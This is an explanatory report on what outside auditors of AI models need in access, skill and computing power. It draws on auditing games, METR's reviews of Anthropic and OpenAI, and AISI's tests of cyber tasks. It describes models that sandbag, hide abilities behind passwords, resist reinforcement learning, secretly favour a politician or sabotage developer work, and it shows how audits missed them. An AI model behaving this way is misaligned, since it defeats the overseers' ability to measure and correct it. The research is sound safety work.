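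When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools, which measure how much the model's decision depends on each part of the input, raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit, mostly because they detected what was in the input rather than which parts drove the decision.

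Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve an auditor's accuracy. The limit depends on I, the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor has already learned from the model's answers and explanations. Even the best possible auditor can gain at most √(I/2) in accuracy from the tool, with I measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points, and if I is zero, the tool can't improve accuracy at all, however skilled the auditor is.

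White-box access should therefore help most with models that don't explain themselves honestly. Those are the models safety auditors most need to catch, so a gain of a few points on them may matter more than it seems.

It is less clear that such gains carry over to flaws nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviours that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The model had apparently inferred a range from the original names instead of working through the arithmetic.

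The researchers collected many cases like this and asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations gave the agent no advantage over just reading the conversation, although the same kinds of tools had helped auditors in earlier games with planted flaws. The tools here usually picked up both what the researchers had changed and the behaviour itself, but rarely connected the two. One tool's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

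This is a narrow test, because an auditor with access to the model could just make the change and observe the result. That is also good news for outsiders, because Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at $1 or $2, and the investigator only had to edit prompts and read answers. But their test doesn't cover the case that worries auditors most, where a model behaves normally in every conversation they think to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also reports that tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains, but it cites Karvonen's work for this, so it isn't independent support.

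A tool's benefit can vary even between flaws of the same kind. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looked for biases planted in models for medical use. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the agent's recovery score for age bias by 0.21.

Access to an earlier version of the model can also help auditors, as it does when they use activation oracles. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those in a real frontier model.

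### What the auditor knows in advance

More information can change what an audit finds even when the model and tools stay the same. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models that secretly favoured a particular politician. A fixed set of black-box tests detected nothing until the auditor knew who the politician was, and even then the detection rate was at most 17%. A separate AI monitor that read samples of the training data did flag some of the examples that caused the loyalty, which suggests that training data can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box tools, so their experiment doesn't show whether access to the weights would have been as useful.

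An auditor with weights but little information can also do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious.

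The team had the models' weights throughout but didn't know how they were trained. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average 2.5. It strongly suspected all three harmless models and declared that Cedar, an underperforming model, was the only one that should be deployed.

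The probes would have led to somewhat better judgements, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them because it had trouble interpreting their results and had no good way to check them. The team had the access it needed but couldn't make full use of it. Lack of skill may be part of the reason, but the methods were also immature, and insiders with the same probes might have had the same doubts.

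In the second phase, the team got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct example brought out ability it had been concealing. The team correctly identified Cedar as underperforming and stopped suspecting one of the harmless models, but it also stopped suspecting Oak, which was underperforming too. The team's score rose from one to two out of five.

An improvement of one model is too small to prove much. The same people had already spent 160 hours with these models, though nobody had told them their results. Time may have held them back more than access did. They never trained Oak on the kind of task where it underperformed, and never trained a harmless model called Yew at all. According to later analysis, that training would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, perhaps leaving only one mistake out of five. Taylor and colleagues warn that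 success in hindsight isn't strong evidence that the team could have won at the time.

The rules also forbade the team from working out which original model each of the five came from, because it could then have compared their scores with the original's. A developer's own staff would know that Cedar came from a much stronger model, and would have been suspicious as soon as its scores came in. The game is therefore a fair test of what an uninformed outsider can do with a model's weights, but it probably understates what the same people could do with an insider's information.

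### When the auditor changes and the access stays the same

The opposite experiment keeps the evidence fixed and changes who reads it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts, along with scores and a report on each model. On its own, the auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs.

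Sam Bowman of Anthropic then read the reports and some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. He judged all five models correctly within the two hours allowed, and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. The automated auditor had already found most of the evidence he needed. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but these warnings got lost when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. Many of the other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour, so the average scores didn't stand out either.

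Bowman had no better access to the models than the automated auditor did. He made better choices about what to read and drew better conclusions from it. But some of this skill may come from doing similar work for Anthropic on its unreleased models. He also started from the automated auditor's work, so the comparison shows how much he added to it, not how well he would have done alone.

Inside information also helped. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on work for Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that they would be hard to distinguish from harmless models without data from that kind of work. The audit was easier because the sabotage spread to some unrelated coding tasks. If it had stayed within Anthropic's own projects, an equally skilled outsider who had never seen those projects could have run thousands of ordinary coding tests and found nothing wrong.

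## How did METR's findings about Anthropic change as its access grew?

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own models several times, with different access each time. These reviews weren't a controlled experiment like the auditing games, and nobody has run one on a real developer. But if METR's conclusions changed along with its access, that would be some evidence that it had lacked information more than skill.

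Five of these reviews help with the question:

| Review | What METR examined | What it worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews |
| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials |
| May 2026 | Risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research | February risk report and some non-public materials |
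| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report |
| 5 November 2026 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data, about 15 interviews, regular help from two Anthropic researchers |

METR's access didn't grow steadily over the year. It could interview Anthropic's staff in 2025, but for the review of 20 October 2026 it had a single document. Its reviews also covered different risks and models, so two conclusions that look inconsistent may both be right.

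### Finding fault with a written argument

Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025 as practice for a report that its safety policy might later require. The study concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data or hide a backdoor in code.

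According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the risk report with and without redactions, a draft critique by an internal team, and samples of data from alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, then followed up in writing and on calls. Its questions included whether training could have put pressure on the model's chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

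METR agreed that the risk was low. For Opus 4.1, it based this conclusion partly on redacted information about how the model differed from Opus 4. Readers of the public version could not check that information, however skilled they were.

Many of METR's objections needed no private information. Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, and METR replied that this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak (sandbagging), since people would then trust it with less. METR answered that a misaligned model might still sandbag while it waited for a better opportunity. A careful outsider could have made both points from the published text. But METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't described its training well enough to show that sandbagging would be difficult, and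 more skill would not have supplied the missing details.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some problems in its own text after METR raised them, and METR had added new issues, so the drop doesn't measure how many objections the extra information answered.

Anthropic redacted little and marked each redaction. It asked METR to assess the redactions publicly, and METR found them reasonable because the missing details could plausibly help competitors. METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

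In March 2026, METR again agreed with Anthropic, this time that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had more doubts about the reasoning than before. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Although METR had the unredacted report, some of its confidence came from public evidence. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

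### The May review

METR's May 2026 review is the best evidence that it could find serious problems without deep access. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that would move the result by ten percentage points in a survey of ten people.

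METR presumably needed some non-public detail to catch the miscounted answer. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which it had shared with METR during other projects. But most of the survey's faults were design faults, which people trained in survey methods learn to look for.

METR also noticed that Anthropic's argument concentrated on the danger of AI automating research completely and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. In November, METR reported something very similar to that possibility, with research progressing much faster, mostly because AI was helping people rather than working alone. METR had recognized in May that this could happen, but it needed far more data to tell whether it was happening.

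Despite its criticism, METR agreed in May that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Limited access let METR show that an argument was weak, but it needed other evidence to judge whether the conclusion was true.

### The public and private August reports

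Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

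Anthropic said publicly that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as defining the relevant threshold as a doubling of the rates of progress before AI assistance. Anthropic reported that growth in its models' abilities was accelerating, but not enough to meet that definition.

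METR's review of 20 October covered the misalignment section, so it can't be compared directly with what METR later said about research speed. METR also examined the public August report, a private version of it, and other non-public data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

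This is good evidence that missing information could mislead a competent reader. If METR is right, even someone who read the public report perfectly would have reached too low an estimate. The evidence about the two versions is weaker, because METR also drew on other data. Some of what METR knew by November may have come from after the report's July cut-off, which would have made the understatement easier to see.

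### What METR saw for the November assessment

METR staff worked on the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its opening pages on uncutnews.ch. The assessment was arranged separately from the agreement on embedded evaluators that Anthropic made on 15 October.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's account of what Anthropic shared with it. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, and historical data on how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and information about which employees had contributed to which advances. Even a skilled tester could work out hardly any of this from a finished model.

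METR's access was limited. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand that excluded the most sensitive subjects. It described the information it received as "relatively narrow" and said that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

METR also had help that few outside evaluators get. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR therefore drew on Anthropic's skill as well as its information, so we can't tell from the result how well it would have done with the same files but without that help.

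### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests into one score for each model, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Two models that were given different tests can then be compared through other models that were given both tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

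METR tested for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The choice of break date can greatly change the measured acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The higher ratio comes almost entirely from one jump of about eight points in two months. METR had several later models to work with, including three unreleased ones that Anthropic finished training between July and October, so a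 single unusual model should have influenced its result less.

METR's overall judgement was a little less precise than its statistical estimate. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. AECI is weighted towards tasks with checkable answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. METR also thought it might be overestimating the acceleration because Anthropic's earlier growth had been unusually low. But the estimate might also be too low, partly because there were signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

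### Why METR thinks AI is the cause

METR thought that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explained most of the current acceleration in scores, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration.

This part of the argument is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of the best score on the public index had already risen by 90% in April 2024. Epoch noted that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. So a change in training methods may be able to produce a speed-up about as large as the one METR found. METR knew much more about Anthropic's methods than the public does, so it may have had good reasons to discount this explanation, but readers can't check them.

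The staff's own estimates are hard to use. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR had reason to be careful with such numbers, because it doubted even the smaller gains reported in its own survey of 349 technical workers. The median self-reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research* page.

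Even if the staff were right, research might not go 12 times as fast. Suppose researchers spend 50 days of a 100-day project writing code and the other 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast. With a different split between coding and waiting, the same gain in coding speed could speed up the project much more or much less.

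Outsiders had already argued with Anthropic about how productivity gains convert into overall progress. Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and guessed that five times as fast would be enough. A reported gain of 12 times, if it is a real gain in working speed, would more than double progress by Redwood's estimate and less than double it by Anthropic's. More access to the survey answers wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how research works.

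### Did access change METR's mind?

METR's change of view is the best evidence that greater access affected its findings. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing compute. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the staff on the project came to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and their general skill can't have changed much in 11 weeks.

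METR said that its understanding of bottlenecks (shortages of compute, data or new ideas that could slow progress) had also "changed several times as we received more detailed information". In the end, it found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. An evaluator who had stopped halfway might well have published a different answer. This is close to a before-and-after comparison with the same people, and it suggests that evaluators lack information more than skill. It doesn't show that each change brought METR closer to the truth, and METR was not confident in its final view.

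Comparisons between the separate reviews are much weaker evidence. Anthropic had trained new models between February and October, and it was using AI far more in its research. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. METR could have been right both that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, as it said in May, and that newer models were speeding up research, as it said in November. METR also did not keep the same team and methods throughout, as it would have in an experiment.

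Mowshowitz doubts that the inside information was necessary. He says the acceleration was already apparent, Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing, and people who were surprised had estimated it wrongly. The published numbers partly support him. He says Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and that including the newest internal models raised this to about 1.9. That change is small compared with METR's confidence interval. The ratio of 1.86 from the Mythos Preview figures had also been public for months.

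But those figures came from Anthropic's own tests, many of them on material that outsiders can't see. A skilled reader could use them only because Anthropic had chosen to release them. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there was a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. Including the unreleased models changed the estimate only slightly, but it made that explanation much harder to defend.

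Well-informed outsiders had also disagreed about the public evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Public revenue figures could mislead too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose.

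In an invented example, one company has $90 million in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $10 million and grows tenfold every year. Each company's growth rate stays constant, but their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. An analyst needs skill to notice this from the combined figures, but good private data on each company would make it obvious.

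Anthropic's own researchers had the most information, and they were unsure too. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, METR said that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to fit it together. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Part of the difficulty, then, is that nobody has a reliable method for measuring how much AI speeds up research. More outside access would let more people work on that problem, but hiring Anthropic's staff would not provide an answer, because they don't have one.

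### The dispute over the redactions

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of particular bottlenecks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

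Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

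METR objected that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". For example, readers can see that METR found no serious bottleneck, but they can't check whether it missed one. METR published a table of the important evidence showing what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions rest on material they can't see.

McCandlish's argument is plausible. If a training method has doubled the pace of progress, describing it would help competitors copy it. METR had accepted similar commercial reasons in 2025, when the redactions were small. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR said that none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text. In November the redacted material was central. Anthropic was also preparing to go public later that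 month, which gave it another reason to protect commercial secrets. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

The hidden evidence also bears on whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR said after reading her colleagues' assessment that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The answer could depend on whether the policy counts all acceleration or only the part that AI caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for a hypothetical 60% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.5 times the old rate. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

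## How much depends on fine-tuning and computing power?

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly examined what the company had written and measured. Evaluators who want to measure a model's abilities themselves need computing power to run it and perhaps to train it further.

### Why prompting can miss an ability

A prompt changes only what the model reads, while fine-tuning changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. This requires a reliable way to score answers, and usually much more compute than supervised fine-tuning, because the model has to produce many attempts.

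When a prompt fails, another that nobody has tried may work better. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who wrote like those users would have underestimated the models. Fine-tuning can avoid this problem because it trains the model toward good answers without anyone having to find the right prompt.

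Testers can fine-tune a model if they have its weights. Otherwise they need a training service, where the developer keeps the weights and runs the training on examples the testers upload. This protects the weights, but the developer decides which training methods to offer. The outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023 had neither, which was one reason OpenAI didn't treat their results as a reliable judgement. They also never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better, so it might have overcome some of the weaknesses they saw.

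### METR's comparison with OpenAI's post-training

A year later, *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (METR, 2024) estimated how much such work can add. METR tested agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service. With the same basic scaffold, the raw model completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6 points). METR estimated the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

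METR then tried to improve the agent itself by rewriting the prompts and adding tools. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, again give or take 6 points, and the increase was not statistically significant.

So the developer's training mattered much more than the outsiders' scaffolding. But METR had less access to the model than OpenAI did. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which didn't offer reinforcement learning, and it thought full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results. METR had also spent only a day or two trying to improve the raw model's performance, so the 5% starting point may be too low.

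The study also contains some evidence about skill. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a careless outside evaluator could easily have underestimated GPT-4, even if a very good one couldn't have made it perform much better.

Improving a finished model costs far less than training one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some enhancements made after training improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the training cost. Outsiders therefore need far less than a developer's budget to do useful work on a model.

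### Abilities hidden on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on models in which they had deliberately hidden abilities, much as the organisers of auditing games plant flaws. They trained the models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the results with the models' scores when given the password.

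For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a complete solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked ability in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password.

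The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model recovered only part of its ability, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but the model has to succeed occasionally. In one of the methods Greenblatt and colleagues used, each round produced 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64. A model that solves 5% of the problems would give about 32 correct answers per round, while a model that solves 0.01% would give about three in all 50 rounds. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that performed very badly.

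In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid models' abilities more thoroughly with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind chosen answers. Taylor and colleagues report that fine-tuning could still recover the abilities, but steering the models' internal activity did not.

In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game too, training on one correct example of a task recovered all the performance that either underperforming model had hidden on that task. But one of the models, Oak, underperformed only on a cybersecurity test, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its score on that test. Training the models to stop refusing didn't help either, though it had worked in some earlier studies. An outsider who has permission to fine-tune but no correct example of the dangerous task could therefore still miss the danger.

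Fine-tuning can also raise a model's scores when it wasn't sandbagging. In two cases, a harmless model improved by 10 percentage points after training on one example. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity test by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The extra points may not matter much for a decision about safeguards, since anyone else who could fine-tune the model might get them too. But an evaluator who took every large gain as proof of sandbagging would wrongly accuse harmless models.

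Real models may be harder to unlock than these. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned to hide it later. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to avoid the successful attempts that reinforcement learning relies on. This kept the models' abilities hidden until training on supervised examples quickly restored them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still calls supervised fine-tuning a strong approach to the problem and the most widely adopted one.

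Training a model on one example takes very little compute. In these experiments, permission to train and a correct answer to train on were scarcer than compute. An outside virologist might supply a better answer than the developer's staff could. But Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to write an ideal answer for open-ended work such as research. They also think that training on one model's examples could disrupt another model's reasoning style.

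### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that it couldn't recall if people fine-tuned them for harm. Before the release, the company's staff tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

They assumed an attacker with good technical skills, strong reinforcement learning software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. First they rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and AI-generated data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

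The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it still scored below the company's closed model o3 on all but one, where it led by one point. Its cybersecurity scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning and extra attempts at each step didn't help much either, and none of the additional methods added more than four points.

Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had already received extensive training as an agent, and that most of its remaining failures were general, such as giving up on a good approach too soon. This fits METR's 2024 result. Once a developer has trained a model well for this kind of work, more effort by the developer or an outside evaluator may add little.

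OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached OpenAI's High level of risk, even after training with its "field-leading training stack". How reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers tried. If an outside group had spent $10,000 on fine-tuning and failed to make the model more dangerous, we would learn little about what an attacker with $1 million could do. OpenAI's software and budget, as well as its staff, made the evidence better.

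OpenAI had also asked METR and others to criticise the method before the release. According to *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review* (METR, 2025), METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had gone through similar training. It could also ask the researchers questions. OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days.

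METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. For example, it asked OpenAI to check a biology test called ProtocolQA more carefully. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. METR also wanted training data more like this test, graphs of how scores rose with inference compute, and figures that separated refusals from lack of ability. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all the urgent ones.

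METR could make these criticisms by reading documents and asking questions, without training any models. That is good evidence of skill, though METR also needed details of the training data that OpenAI doesn't normally share.

But METR couldn't have repeated the experiment with what it had been given. It would have needed OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, its internal datasets and a great deal of compute. METR also couldn't check how OpenAI got from the test scores to its conclusion about risk. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High biological and chemical risk in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

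The review also didn't consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, or what might happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker trained the model and shared the result. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft. METR said this did not change its conclusions.

### How results rise with inference compute

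Evaluators also need compute to run a model for long enough. They usually limit how many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) an agent can use on each task. An agent that runs out may fail a task it could have finished with more.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, measures how success on cybersecurity tasks depends on computing power. It draws on tests by AISI staff and the security company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

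Each further gain takes more tokens than the one before. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of a little over 5 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the pattern held, the success rate would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens and about 40% with 200 million.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported larger differences. It measured the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimated the length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For the best models on its narrow cyber tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. So if two equally skilled teams tested the same model, the one with the smaller token budget would report that it was far less capable.

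Using more tokens doesn't always take more skill. In simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, which improved results by up to 59%. AISI says this took no particular technical sophistication from the person running the model.

Skill still matters in other ways. To make use of 50 million tokens, AISI's agents needed a tool that condensed their earlier work to fit in the model's limited memory. Evaluators also have to judge when to stop. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong.

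More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. It also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

Even AISI, a government body that tests models before release, has not found the upper limit of models' cybersecurity abilities. It gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and the model was still improving when it had used them all. In May, AISI used only 2.5 million tokens per task to measure how fast models were progressing. It called this budget relatively low but kept it so that it could compare models.

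Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Outside evaluators with fixed token budgets will therefore increasingly underestimate new models, even if the evaluators remain just as skilled.

### What an evaluation costs

AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's ranged from less than $1 to nearly $100. AISI doesn't give a total for a whole evaluation, but at $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, the number of AISI's cyber tasks in one of its July analyses, would cost roughly $7,800.

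| Illustrative cost of 780 runs | Per run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's average, up to 50 million tokens | $10 | $7,800 |
| AISI's upper bound, 50 million tokens | $60 | $46,800 |
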